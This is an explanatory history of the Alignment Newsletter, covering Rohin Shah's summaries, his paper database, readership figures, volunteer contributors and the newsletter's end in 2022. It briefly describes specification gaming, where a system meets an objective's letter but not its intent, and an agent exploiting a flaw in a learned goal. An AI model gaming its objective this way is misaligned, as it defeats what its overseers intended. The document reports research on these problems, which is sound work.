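# How the Alignment Newsletter Used Additional Summarizers to Track AI Alignment Research

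## What the Alignment Newsletter was and what it cost to write

The Alignment Newsletter was an email publication in which Rohin Shah and a changing group of contributors summarized new research on AI alignment and gave their opinions of it. Shah was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley when he made it public in April 2018. It came out weekly for most of its run and stopped after issue 173, in July 2022.

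AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It is part of the wider field of AI safety, which *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes as the search for causes of unintended behavior in machine learning systems and for tools that make those systems safe and reliable. In 2018 alignment research was hard to follow because it was scattered across papers on the preprint server arXiv, posts on forums such as LessWrong, and blogs. Shah found his material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for sifting preprints. By April 2019 he thought Twitter had become less useful for this and Arxiv Sanity had mostly stopped working.

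### From a seminar to a public newsletter

The idea came out of a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that the researchers take turns finding new papers and sending them to each other. Shah already had a system for doing this, so he offered to do it for everybody. He was also summarizing papers for his own notes, so he added a quick summary to each link and told his colleagues in which cases they should read the original.

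According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), the center incubated the project during 2018. In practice, that meant just under two months of internal issues. By the fourth issue, Shah had realized that he could not summarize everything he found, so he began sending some links without summaries and sorting the items into more categories. He tested the newsletter internally first because people have limited willingness to try new things, and a bad launch would use some of it up. He thought his own newsletter would have struggled if several earlier attempts had already fizzled out. He privately committed to at least six months of issues, provided other people found them valuable.

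The first public issue went out on April 9, 2018, to Shah and one test recipient. By the second issue, a week later, his announcement had brought the total to 141 subscribers.

### The parts of an issue

Issue 94, from 2020, has all the usual parts. It opens with the highlights, here a single forum post by John Wentworth, *Alignment as Translation*. The entry lists the title, Wentworth's name and the summarizer, in this case Shah. The summary sets out Wentworth's view that as AI systems know more, the bottleneck will be the interface, because people and AI systems may divide the world into very different concepts and someone has to translate between them without losing the meaning. A separate paragraph labeled "Rohin's opinion" follows. Shah likes the view but doubts that translation is the central problem. If it were, he would start with something like an off switch, but he thinks that would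 fail because the AI system is optimizing for something.

Below the highlights, items are grouped by topic. "Technical AI alignment" has subheadings for agent foundations (the theory of what an agent is and how it should reason), learning human intent, groups of agents, forecasting and miscellany. "Other progress in AI" covers ordinary machine learning, such as a paper on robots that learn to move like animals. One post, by Jessica Taylor, has only a link. A contributor credited as Zach summarizes a paper on imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying demonstrations, and adds an opinion under his own name. He finds the results promising but notes that the paper has no experiments that remove parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered.

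Shah wrote down the rule behind this format in 2021. A summary contains claims that the work's authors would agree with, while an opinion contains Shah's own beliefs, which the authors may or may not share. He chose the highlights by asking whether most technical alignment researchers would find the item useful to read. An excellent paper full of practical tips on training from human feedback might therefore miss the highlights, because most researchers did not train systems that way. *Ai Newsletters* (2018), a list of recommendations by CHAI colleague Rosie Campbell, points readers who are short on time to the highlights.

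Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. Researchers publish work they think is important, and many write to impress, so readers outside the subfield benefit from the view of someone who did not do the work. Shah kept strong criticism out of the public version and put it in a separate one for CHAI, partly because he expected that talking to a paper's authors would improve his opinion of it about nine times in ten. He accepted that readers of the public version could get a wrong impression of what he thought.

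### Summaries that advertise and summaries that explain

The format took a while to settle. Issue 1 had no opinions as such; each summary ended by answering the question "Should you read it?" The first item was Victoria Krakovna's list of examples of specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student copies a classmate's homework. Shah described the list in one sentence, said he had found several new and entertaining examples in it, and asked readers to send in more.

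He later called this kind of summary an advertisement. It states the problem and the result, but not how the authors got from one to the other, and is meant to help the reader decide whether to open the paper. The other kind, an explanation, also gives the key insight, unpacks the jargon, and includes examples, so that the reader can skip the paper.

A summary from 2021 shows the difference. It covers a paper by Zhangjie Cao, Minae Kwon and colleagues on fine-tuning, the further training of an agent that has already learned one task so that it can do another. Shah starts with a robot that has learned to walk past a person on the right. Suppose someone wants it to pass on the left, but can only change its path a little at a time. At some point the changes will produce a path that hits the person. Fine-tuning also makes small changes, so it should fail wherever a very bad outcome lies between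 the old behavior and the new. The paper's solution is to train the agent first in a simulation without the penalty for the bad outcome, so that it can reach the new behavior, and then gradually restore the penalty. A reader who stops there has the main idea and a rough sense of the paper's term "homotopy class" (a set of paths that one can bend into each other without hitting the obstacle).

Over three years, Shah moved from summaries that advertised papers toward summaries that explained them, and sometimes devoted a whole issue to one topic. Explanations are harder to write because the writer has to find the key insight first, while an advertisement needs little more than the paper's claims. Readers also have to trust an explanation more, since they may never read the original.

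### The database behind the email

Shah said that people knew him as the person who summarized a bunch of papers every week, but that they should think of him as the person who maintained a "giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers". In this view, the email was only the changelog, a programmer's list of what is new since the last version. He had built the spreadsheet before the first public issue, to replace a Google Doc of his reading, and a script he wrote generated each email from it. The script produced both the public version and the one for CHAI, and it stopped with an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if it did not recognize the summarizer's name. Later he added a tag that linked a summary to earlier entries, so that readers could find the issue that had introduced an unfamiliar method.

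Shah suggested three uses for the database. Someone starting a literature review could use the summaries in the relevant category to choose what to read in full. Someone who found an interesting paper could search for its title and read the summary and opinion first. Someone with an idea could search for related words. This was most useful for ideas from forums and blogs, since Google Scholar already worked for academic ones. Shah used the database in these ways a couple of times a week, but he acknowledged that he was the best-placed user because the categories made sense to him and he had added most of the entries himself.

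It was an incomplete record of the field. It contained little from before 2018, and it covered little agent foundations work because Shah found much of it hard to understand. Coverage depended on what one person understood well, which matters more for a database than for a weekly email because people use a database to find out what exists.

### Who read it

Shah got these figures from the email service at the end of the first year and again two years later. The clicks per issue are calculated from his percentages.

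| | April 2019 | Spring 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Opens per issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| Clicks per issue | about 90–130 | about 100 |

Shah did not publicize the newsletter after the initial announcement. Some of the early jumps in subscribers came from other people's recommendations. The largest of these, 112 subscribers in a week, came from a tweet by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Later growth was by word of mouth.

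Opens doubled while clicks hardly changed. Shah suggested that readers who get an explanation have less need to click through, which fits the change in his summaries. He was also covering fewer items. More people may also have been opening the email, skimming it and closing it, and Shah thought some readers did this. The figures exclude people who followed the newsletter elsewhere. Shah posted the issues to LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter, Xiaohu Zhu translated them into Mandarin, and Robert Miles read them aloud for a podcast that was still running in 2022, when the Alignment Newsletter Podcast released *Alignment Newsletter #172*.

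He was puzzled about who the subscribers were. He estimated that if most researchers in technical AI safety, strategy and policy had signed up, they would account for only 100 to 200 of the 889. So he drew 25 subscribers at random and looked them up. He had met eight and heard of two more. By his rough sorting, four belonged to the community concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), two were AI researchers sympathetic to that concern, three were students, three were people with an interest in AI and existential risk, and two worked with AI startups. Six were researchers with no visible interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find the other five.

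With a sample of only 25, a count of six is compatible with anything from about a tenth of the list to nearly half of it. The exercise does show that a good part of the audience lay outside the group Shah was writing for, and he could not tell what those people got from the newsletter. He considered whether it gave them an illusion of understanding, or the pleasure of belonging to an elite who could follow the jargon, but he thought it more likely that he had overestimated how hard it was to read. A college student cheerfully replied that the part about the elite might well be true in their own case, for now.

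He learned little more from comments. Leaving aside one colleague at CHAI, he heard something about the content once every three or four weeks. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the index of issues on LessWrong, lists a comment count for each issue, and 34 of the first 52 have zero comments. Readers may have stayed silent because Shah was right, because he was telling them what they already believed, or because they used the email as a reading list and had nothing to dispute. One reader said people had more ordinary reasons not to comment, since email subscribers would never see a comment on the forum and an author who avoids harsh judgments gives nobody an urgent need to correct him. Issue 80, on whether AI risk might be solved without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future, has 95 comments. Comment counts probably reflect how contentious a topic was more than how useful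 an issue was.

### Hours spent, and whether they were worth it

Each issue in the first year took about 15 hours of Shah's time. The first two contributors, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, eventually added another two to five hours. Choosing what to cover took about five minutes an item, and most of the time went into reading and writing. The total for the year was 700 to 800 hours.

Shah would have read and summarized many of the papers anyway, so he counted only 300 or 400 of those hours as extra work for the newsletter. That is still a lot for a PhD student, and he compared it to the time he had put into two of his research projects combined, including the papers, blog posts and talks. At the start, when he wanted to read widely for his own education, the extra work took four or five hours a week. A year later he was less keen to, and it took eight to ten, although the total time per issue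 had barely changed.

Shah spent 15 hours on an issue that was opened about 450 times, or two minutes per open. If all of the 100 to 200 researchers he was writing for read it, the issue had to save each of them between four and a half and nine minutes to make up for the time he spent. Anyone who would otherwise have had to find and skim the papers alone would easily save that much. This estimate is crude, though, because it treats everyone's time as equally valuable and doesn't account for whether the researchers would have looked for those papers at all.

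The newsletter was meant to do more than save time. Shah thought most of its value came from making technical researchers aware of areas outside their own, though he conceded that it might not do this at all. Newcomers might also be using it to learn the field without a mentor. He was fairly confident that it improved the reputation of AI safety, CHAI and himself, but that alone would not have justified the hours he spent on it. The deciding factor for him was that people in the field kept thanking him. His best guess was that the newsletter was worth the time it took, but he saw a real chance that better information would change his mind.

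A reader survey in 2021 received 66 responses. On a scale of one to five, the newsletter averaged 4.47, regular summaries 4.27, opinions 3.95 and issues on a single topic 3.88. The benefit respondents mentioned most was keeping up with the field, especially work that did not appear on the Alignment Forum. This is the most direct evidence from readers in those years, and it suggests the newsletter served the purpose Shah cared about most. But fewer than 3% of subscribers responded, people in the field were more likely to respond than the typical reader, and anyone who had given up on the newsletter had little reason to reply. None of these measures could show whether a researcher had changed a project, or avoided repeating someone else's, because of something in an issue.

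Meanwhile, the literature kept growing, especially after the Alignment Forum opened. In April 2019, Shah expected he would not be able to keep up, and he leaned toward summarizing a smaller share of the work and adding the rest to the database as links without summaries.

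## How contributors were recruited and how an issue was produced

Shah needed only about five minutes to decide whether to include an item, so he could have sorted a hundred papers in a little over eight hours, about half the time that went into a single issue. As the literature grew, most of the extra work was therefore in reading papers rather than choosing them, and other people could take over some of the reading.

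*Alignment Newsletter #28* (Shah, 2018), from October of the first year, suggests how much went unsummarized and perhaps unread. Excluding news, it lists 22 items, 11 with summaries and 11 with only links. One of the items without a summary is the paper on BERT, a Google language model that many other researchers soon built on. Some of the linked items may have interested Shah less than the ones he summarized.

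### The first two contributors

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, volunteered to write summaries in September 2018 and covered a variety of topics. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, joined soon after to cover robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and uncertainty (how well it can tell when it may be wrong). The newsletter did not yet have a formal application process.

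To include the new summarizers, Shah only had to add a column for the summarizer's name to his spreadsheet and change a few lines of the script. In *Alignment Newsletter #23* (Shah, 2018), five weeks before issue 28, the comments have the heading "My opinion", since they could only be Shah's. By issue 28 the headings are "Rohin's opinion", "Richard's opinion" and "Dan H's opinion". When Hendrycks joined, Shah told readers that he was reviewing some of the summaries and expected to review less over time.

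Ngo and Hendrycks each wrote two of the 11 summaries in issue 28. One of Hendrycks's was the issue's only highlight. It covers a paper by Justin Gilmer, George Dahl and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model misclassify them. Gilmer and his colleagues argue that much of this research assumes an attacker has to keep the changes imperceptible, whereas real attackers can often submit whatever they like. Hendrycks called it his favorite paper of the year, and thought much of the current work was solving a simplified problem before moving on to a realistic one. Ranking a paper against the year's other work requires following the subfield, and Shah could now publish that judgment without following it himself.

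By April 2019, the additional summarizers' two to five hours made up between an eighth and a quarter of the work on an issue. Shah's own hours stayed about the same because their help went into longer summaries and wider coverage.

### The alternatives Shah considered

Shah did not think he could keep outsourcing work like this in the long term. He expected problems with coordination and maintaining quality. Still, he listed three ways it might work.

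- He could pay people, in the hope of finding contributors with more time to give. A few of them could then do more of the work, and a small team would be easier to coordinate and to hold to a standard.
- He could let anyone submit a summary of something they had read, and write the opinions himself. Checking and fixing a summary might be easier than writing one.
- He could write good guides for new summarizers, so that each one needed less training and supervision.

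It is hard to say how much time open submissions would have saved. An editor who has not read the paper can improve a summary's prose but cannot tell whether the summary has the key insight right. In an explanation, the key insight is the most important thing to check, because readers might use the explanation in place of the paper.

Shah preferred to cover less. The newsletter was already so long that people probably did not read all of it, so more summaries would mainly have made the database more complete, and he did not think this was worth the effort. He said he might change his mind if he better understood what researchers got from the newsletter.

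One reader suggested that Shah give each of the most important papers its own post on the Alignment Forum, with his summary and opinion. People would then have an obvious place to discuss the paper and could correct him before the email went out, and some might send in their own summaries. Shah expected very few people apart from that reader to comment, but he thought it was worth trying.

The most ambitious proposal came from a commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources). The newsletter had several contributors and Shah was starting to act as an editor, so the commenter thought it was a good time to give it a more formal structure, either as its own small publishing organization or within an existing one. The commenter preferred a separate organization because readers would worry less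 about bias from a company such as DeepMind, and thought that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job. A grant or subscriptions could pay for it. The commenter's model for subscriptions was Ben Thompson's business newsletter *Stratechery*, which they believed made over $1 million a year from readers paying $10 a month.

A grant was a realistic way to fund the newsletter, unlike paid subscriptions. Shah had 889 readers, none of whom paid. If one in twenty had agreed to pay $10 a month, the newsletter would have earned about $5,000 a year. Earning $1 million a year at that price takes more than 8,000 paying readers.

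Shah replied that setting up an organization had a high fixed cost and little benefit, although it might make more sense if he were also paying writers and editors. He expected that if he worked on the newsletter full-time, it would get about twice as long and people would not read most of it. The commenter answered that as the amount of research grows, it takes longer to work out what is important, and Shah then gave his figure of five minutes an item.

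Shah's reply about length is a convincing reason not to make the newsletter his own full-time job, but a weaker one against hiring someone else, since an editor could have kept it the same length and freed Shah's time. In another exchange on the same page, a different commenter thought an exhaustive public database of safety research would be very valuable, but wondered whether a company with a safety team was already building one internally. Shah was 95% confident that nobody was. He agreed that the database would be valuable, but thought a full-time researcher like himself would do more good through research than by summarizing everything.

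### The call for contributors

Four months later, Shah looked for other people to write summaries. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) explained that he had been putting less time into the newsletter, which was coming out every other week, because he had become more optimistic about his other work and was learning less from reading papers than he had at the start. More material was also coming out. As a result, he had a backlog of over 100 articles that he probably wanted to send out.

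Shah also wanted more writers because he thought that, as he learned more and developed idiosyncratic beliefs, he had become worse at reading a post from its author's point of view. He compared this to an Ideological Turing Test, in which someone tries to describe a position they do not hold so well that nobody can tell them apart from a person who does. He thought he would now do worse on this test unless he put a lot of effort into it. He expected more writers to give the newsletter a better spread of opinions.

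Shah wanted to recruit a publisher and several content creators. The publisher would compile the finished summaries and opinions into an issue, send it out for proofreading, fix the typos and update the database, which took Shah about half an hour per issue. He hoped the publisher would also improve the design, test different versions to see what readers engaged with, and publicize the newsletter, none of which he had found time to do. He expected the whole role to take one to three hours a week. The content creators would choose articles that interested them and write the summaries and opinions. By his estimate, a publisher who did only the existing tasks would save him half an hour out of about 15 hours. Content creators, unlike the publisher, could help reduce the backlog, and most of the call is about them.

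To apply, a candidate filled out a form and wrote a sample summary and opinion. Shah suggested six articles, including a forum post on aligning a toy model of optimization and papers on adversarial examples and on deep reinforcement learning (training an agent by rewarding it for good results). Candidates could also choose anything else the newsletter had not covered. Shah expected this to take one to four hours. The sample was a realistic test because it was the same work contributors would do, and Shah could publish it with the candidate's permission. Applications were open for a little over two weeks, until September 6.

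Shah asked only for basic familiarity with the arguments about AI safety, medium familiarity with the topic the person would write about, and good writing skills, not a degree or a research position. He told people who were unsure about their writing to apply anyway and let him judge from the sample. The commitment was more demanding, since he wanted contributors who were likely to write at least 20 summaries over time, including at least four in the first month so that they could learn the job.

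He made an exception for people with deep expertise in a topic the newsletter seldom covered. His example was formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. These specialists only had to be likely to summarize the relevant papers for the next six months. The exception makes sense because there might not be 20 papers on such a topic, and without a specialist the newsletter might have covered none of them.

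Shah told contributors that they would get better at analytical writing, learn about safety from the papers, and have an impact, because they would probably be the reason the newsletter came out weekly again. He was less sure about the other benefits. They might learn more from his feedback, but he did not know how much of it would be about AI safety rather than writing. They might build a reputation, as he had, but he did not know how far his experience would apply to them. They might also be paid. Shah had not thought much about this, but he expected that he could get a grant if he decided it was worthwhile. His main worry was that the paperwork and taxes would take as much time as the contributors saved him, though he thought this was unlikely.

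Shah called the effort experimental and put the chance that it would become long-term at about 80%. He took on six people. If each wrote 20 summaries, the total of 120 would be about enough to clear the backlog once. But at issue 28's rate of 11 summaries per issue, 120 would fill only about 11 issues, or less than three months of a weekly newsletter. To cover more of the field permanently, Shah needed contributors who wrote well over 20 summaries each, or a steady supply of new contributors.

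The same numbers give a rough estimate of the contributors' time. If every summary took as long as the sample, 20 summaries would take one person between 20 and 80 hours, and all six people between 120 and 480 hours in total. The upper end is more than the 300 to 400 extra hours Shah had spent on the newsletter in its first year. Practice probably made people faster, but this is still a lot of work to ask of volunteers, which helps explain why he brought up pay.

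By September 28, about three weeks after the deadline, the main uncertainties had been resolved. CHAI announced that everyone helping with the newsletter could now choose to be paid, that new members would apply through a formal process, and that the team had standardized its processes, norms and standards. Shah had therefore adopted one of his April ideas, paying people, and something close to another, a guide for new summarizers, since shared standards serve much the same purpose. He did not open the newsletter to public submissions.

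### From article to database entry

An issue began with contributors choosing articles that interested them. This suited volunteers and let specialists stay with their own subject, but an article nobody wanted would fall to Shah or stay in the backlog. The contributor wrote a summary, usually with an opinion, and Shah gave feedback. He could also add his own opinion below the contributor's. In issue 105, for example, a contributor named Nicholas summarized David Roodman's model of economic growth since 10,000 BCE and gave his opinion of it, and Shah's opinion comes directly after.

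By 2021, Shah often let researchers comment on both the summary and the opinion of their work before publication. They were usually happy overall, with a few specific corrections. He also usually left out claims he thought were wrong, unless they were central to the article. This kept summaries short and reliable, but it could give readers who relied on them a better impression of an article than its full text deserved.

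The finished text went into the spreadsheet with the summarizer's name and the category. The database and the email both used this entry, so contributors did not have to write anything twice. The publisher then had the issue proofread, corrected it and sent it out.

Shah could correct published mistakes in a later issue. For example, a paper by Smitha Milli and colleagues shows that someone can reconstruct a model from explanations of its decisions when those explanations use gradients (measures of how much the output changes when the input does). In issue 16, Shah suggested that adding noise to the gradients would prevent this. Milli pointed out that some of the paper's experiments already did something similar and could still recover the model, so Shah told readers in issue 23 that noise might not help.

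### The team

Georg Arndt took over from Shah as publisher in September 2019. *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2021) lists Arndt with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford. By then Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that gives free services to university research groups, was also helping. The two handled publishing and organization so that Shah could work mainly on the content. In March 2020 the newsletter got a new design that made it look much less like a wall of text. Redesigning it was one of the jobs Shah had hoped a publisher would take on.

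Besides Ngo and Hendrycks, the summarizers included Asya Bergal, Cody Wild, Nicholas Joseph, Flo Dorner, Sudhanshu Kasewa and Zach Robertson. They are normally credited in the issues by first name only, so Robertson appears as "Zach" and Joseph as "Nicholas".

The sources differ on the size of the team. CHAI counted eight active summarizers in September 2019, which matches the total of Ngo, Hendrycks and six recruits. In 2021, Shah also said there were six recruits, but he said this made nine people, not including himself, who could in theory contribute. He did not say who the ninth was. Somebody may have joined outside the call, or he may have miscounted. The two figures also measure different things, because CHAI counted only active summarizers, while Shah counted everyone who could still send him a summary.

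## What the contributors added and why the arrangement ended

Shah recruited the team in 2019 to get back to weekly issues, work through his backlog and publish a wider range of opinions. The schedule is the easiest of these goals to check. When he wrote his three-year retrospective in spring 2021, the newsletter had reached issue 145, twelve short of where a weekly schedule would have put it. He remembered skipping only a couple of weeks and was puzzled until he saw in his own call for contributors that the newsletter had come out every other week in the summer of 2019.

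Most of the weeks the newsletter skipped came before the new contributors started. Issue 62 mentions Shah's call, so he cannot have sent it before August 21, 2019. On a weekly schedule it would have been due on June 10, so the newsletter was about ten issues behind by then. Over the next year and a half it published 83 issues in roughly 85 weeks, falling only two further behind.

Shah thought the contributors were probably why the newsletter came out more regularly. That explains the recovery in 2019 well, but the steady schedule afterwards less well. Georg Arndt had taken over publishing, Shah was covering fewer items, and the newsletter still came out nearly every week in early 2021, when the contributors were writing very little.

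Shah also said that the contributors were even easier to train than he had expected and that he spent less time on the newsletter, though he gave no new figure for his hours. He did not say what happened to the backlog of over 100 articles. He was becoming more selective, so he may have dropped some of them.

### Who wrote the summaries

Each summary has its writer's name on it, so each person's summaries can be counted. The table covers five issues of the Alignment Newsletter: issue 28, from before the call; issues 94 and 105, from 2020; and issues 149 and 152, from 2021. It leaves out news, job ads and links without summaries.

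| Issue | Year | Summaries | By contributors | Who, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2018 | 11 | 4 | Hendrycks (2, including adversarial examples), Ngo (2) |
| 94 | 2020 | 8 | 1 | Robertson (imitation learning) |
| 105 | 2020 | 9 | 2 | Joseph (economic growth), Robertson (learning from preferences) |
| 149 | 2021 | 5 | 0 | |
| 152 | 2021 | 9 | 0 | |

Two contributors wrote over a third of the summaries in issue 28. In the two issues from 2020, when Shah had a much larger team, contributors wrote three of the 17 summaries. This is a small sample from a run of 173 issues, and it excludes the autumn of 2019, when the team was probably most productive. Shah had asked each recruit for at least four summaries in the first month. If all six did this, they wrote at least 24, or about six per weekly issue. The table is therefore a poor guide to how much the team wrote in total, though it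 fits Shah's statement in 2021 that he was still writing most of the content.

Some contributors' subjects were much further from Shah's own than others. Hendrycks specialized in robustness, which Shah did not follow closely, while Ngo covered a wide range of topics. In early 2019, for example, Ngo gave his opinion of an OpenAI paper that called for experiments with human debaters to study a safety method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He thought the paper was sensible but had some doubts about how much human debates could reveal about AI debaters that are better than any human.

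Robertson's two summaries are on learning from human demonstrations and preferences, which is close to the area Shah had covered most thoroughly from the beginning. The one in issue 105 covers Bayesian REX, a method that infers what a person wants from demonstrations the person has ranked. It can test 100,000 guesses about the person's goal in five minutes on an ordinary PC. Robertson pointed out that the rankings provide more information than demonstrations alone. He also liked that the method tracks its uncertainty, because the score of an agent exploiting a flaw in the learned goal should then be very uncertain. Shah could have written this entry himself, so it mainly saved him time.

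### A second view of economic growth

Nicholas Joseph's entry on David Roodman's growth model, also in issue 105, is the best example in the sample of a contributor adding a view missing from Shah's own comment. Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to the present. The time it takes to double has been getting shorter, whereas under exponential growth it would have stayed constant.

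This makes a big difference to the forecast. Suppose one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, the next 25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take only 200 years in total, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. When Roodman fitted a curve of this general kind to the historical data, it went to infinity around 2047. He argued that growth accelerates because people reinvest some of what they produce in better technology, which makes the economy grow faster and leaves more to reinvest.

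Roodman then added randomness to the model and checked how surprising each period was, given only the data before it. Growth during and after the industrial revolution was above the 90th percentile of what the model predicted, while growth over the last 30 years was around the 25th. Joseph notes in the summary that a good model can be wrong about one period but probably should not keep being wrong in the same direction.

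Joseph said in his opinion on the work that the results surprised him and he was not sure what to conclude. The accelerating curve fits the long history very well, but a plain exponential fits the last 70 years quite well, and he could not tell which, if either, was relevant to the future. He also wanted to see data on how much of the world's output people had actually reinvested in technology.

Shah was more definite. He thought the explosive growth in some arguments about AI risk was plausible, despite how crazy it sounds, although growth would hit some limit before infinity. Readers who saw only Shah's comment would have missed Joseph's point about the last 70 years, which is a good reason to be careful with the long trend.

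### Subjects the team did not cover

Nothing in the sample suggests that contributors filled the gap in coverage of agent foundations, the subject Shah had found hard to understand. The only agent foundations item in issue 94, Jessica Taylor's post on logical counterfactuals (how an agent should reason about what would happen if it took an action it won't take), has no summary. Issue 105 also has one agent foundations item, and Shah wrote its summary.

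Shah later covered more of this work himself, and the gap seems to have narrowed mostly because he learned more. His index lists an issue on Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to divide the world into an agent and its environment, and another on finite factored sets, a related tool for reasoning about cause and time. In issue 148 he explained a post on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can reason about a world too big for it to model.

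In 2019, Shah gave formal verification as an example of a subject for which he wanted a specialist. Two years later, issue 152 included a post by Quinn Dougherty on whether formal verification could help with alignment. Dougherty was fairly pessimistic, because verification needs a precise specification of what "safe" means and nobody seems to expect to have one. Shah summarized the post without giving an opinion of it, but a specialist could have told readers whether Dougherty was right.

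In 2019 Shah had worried that his own posts did not get a fresh perspective in the newsletter, and he saw no easy solution. Contributors could have provided that perspective, but in issue 149 Shah himself summarized a paper he had co-authored, on inferring what people want from the state they have left the world in, and nobody gave an opinion of it.

### The worry about information cascades

Shah thought the most serious harm the newsletter could do was to cause an information cascade. Nearly everyone in the field read it, so they might all come to believe something just because it had appeared there. Each would then see that everyone else agreed and become much too confident.

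He was not very worried, for three reasons. First, the newsletter covered so much that a single idea was unlikely to spread widely, since some readers would always forget it, which left only the big ideas he repeated often. Second, the clearest example of these was his opposition to the general approach of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, and their approach was still common among researchers after a year of the newsletter. Third, he doubted that researchers would adopt a big idea just because their colleagues believed it, though they might give it too much weight.

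The Bostrom and Yudkowsky example is weaker evidence than it looks, because most researchers already had a view about that approach and it had plenty of defenders. A cascade is more likely to start with a paper outside readers' own subfield, where they have no view and little reason to check.

Shah made much the same point in the comments. One reader thought the risk was very low, because the newsletter made it obvious that the opinions were Shah's and often differed from the authors'. Shah replied that people agree uncritically with journalists too, and that he was mainly worried about researchers who worked in other areas. He agreed with the reader that the field was unusually alert to cascades, which was the main reason he was not too worried, but he was not confident that this alertness was enough. In another exchange, on the EA Forum, he accepted that whatever the newsletter covered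 was strongly amplified among AI safety researchers.

The reader suggested that other people write summaries and opinions. The reader expected that if two or more contributors gave different opinions of the same paper, it would "kill the cascade dead" for that paper and remind people to evaluate other papers for themselves.

In the four sampled issues from 2020 and 2021, no paper has opinions from two contributors, and only Roodman's has two opinions, one from Joseph and one from Shah. That entry was roughly what the reader had in mind, because Joseph and Shah drew different lessons from the same model. Shah wrote every opinion in the 2021 issues.

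### Why Shah did not recruit again

By spring 2021, at most four of the nine possible contributors were still writing summaries, and only occasionally. Shah did not say why the others stopped, and the contributors do not seem to have published their own accounts.

He still thought the additional contributors had "worked out great". Most of the new ones wrote a fair number of good summaries before they gradually stopped contributing. He had always expected to need new people occasionally, and he asked readers to see the ending as his decision not to continue a program that had worked. He was still happy to take on anyone who would commit to about 20 summaries.

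Shah probably could have found more contributors if he had wanted them, though nobody can be sure because he did not try again. His only call had brought in six people in a little over two weeks, and he had added a note to it saying that so many people were interested in being the publisher that he would be shocked if none of them worked out. This makes it less likely that he was putting a good face on people quitting.

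He explained that the newsletter had changed. In his first year and a half in AI safety, everything had seemed confusing and his views had changed every couple of months. They settled soon after the first retrospective. In 2021 he still felt good about what he had said in an August 2019 conversation, but he doubted that at the time of that conversation he would have endorsed his views from a year earlier. With a firmer view of the field, he became more selective and chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He said other researchers would probably choose quite different articles.

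In 2019, Shah wanted more writers partly because his beliefs were becoming idiosyncratic. By 2021, he was comfortable with a newsletter about those beliefs, so he had less need for other writers. He acknowledged that the newsletter was no longer as good an overview of the field, though he thought it was still pretty good, and he warned readers not to treat it as an evaluation of people's work.

### The editorial policy and the survey

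In issue 149, about a month after the reader survey, Shah described how he chose articles, because a couple of respondents had asked him to. He said he was only describing his current practice, which might change. An article had to contain a new idea that the newsletter had not covered, with enough evidence to convince him that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He usually left out replications unless he had doubted the original result. He also looked for a way the idea might help an alignment researcher.

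At first only a few subfields seemed relevant, and he tried to cover most of the good work in them. He later became excited about many more subfields and had "basically no hope" of keeping up with them all, so he relied on quick judgments about which papers would be exciting and left out many good ones. He still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post that was directly about alignment.

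In the retrospective, Shah said he covered less because he had firmer views about what mattered. In issue 149, he said it was also because more subjects interested him than one person could follow. Specialist contributors could have helped with that, so the case for having them was still fairly strong when he let the program end.

The survey results also gave him some reason to keep a broader newsletter. The benefit respondents mentioned most was keeping up with the field, the purpose he had moved away from. They gave the lowest rating of any component, 3.88 out of 5, to issues devoted to one long summary, which he had been writing more often. The newsletter as a source of interesting things to read got 3.91, and the highlights got 4.02. These differences mean very little with so few responses, but regular summaries did clearly better.

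Shah was surprised, because people had told him unprompted that they especially liked the long summaries. He decided to write somewhat fewer of them. He would still give a whole issue to something like a major report on AI timelines, but might write something shorter about infra-Bayesianism.

One or two respondents wanted links to interesting papers that Shah had no time to summarize. He had stopped including these because nobody seemed to click on them. A reader then suggested listing the papers as a public "request for summaries" and promising to publish any good ones people sent in. This was an easy way to get contributors back, since volunteers would not have to commit to 20 summaries and Shah would request only papers he already wanted to cover. He called the idea intriguing and said it might be worth trying. Issue 152, published a few weeks later, contains no such request.

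### The last issues

The newsletter continued for about nine months after the retrospective, until issue 171 in January 2022, and then paused for several months. In issue 172, Shah apologized for the long hiatus, saying he had been really busy and also "a bit tired of writing it". He intended to start again but could not promise weekly issues. The issue lists job ads, prizes and other announcements whose deadlines had not yet passed, and has no research summaries. One announcement was for a survey about which resources people used to keep track of alignment research. The newsletter's podcast released its recording of the issue on July 5, 2022.

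Issue 173 of the Alignment Newsletter followed about two weeks later, with six research summaries and eight news items, all by Shah. One of the two highlights is a DeepMind paper on Chinchilla, a language model. Shah explains how the researchers trained models of different sizes with the same amount of computation, found which size did best, and repeated this for larger amounts. They concluded that developers should increase the size of a model and its training data at the same rate. With ten times the computation, both should be about 3.2 times as large, whereas earlier research had suggested making the model 5.5 times as large and the training data only 1.8 times as large.

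Shah worked at DeepMind by then, and the other highlight is also a DeepMind paper. An opinion from someone outside the company would have been useful, but Shah wrote all the opinions in the issue.

The issue ends with job ads, without a farewell or any hint that it is the last. Shah's index and the episode list of the Alignment Newsletter podcast both stop there. Shah does not seem to have published a closing statement, so any account of why he stopped for good is an inference. The most likely reasons are the lack of time and motivation he had just cited for the hiatus.

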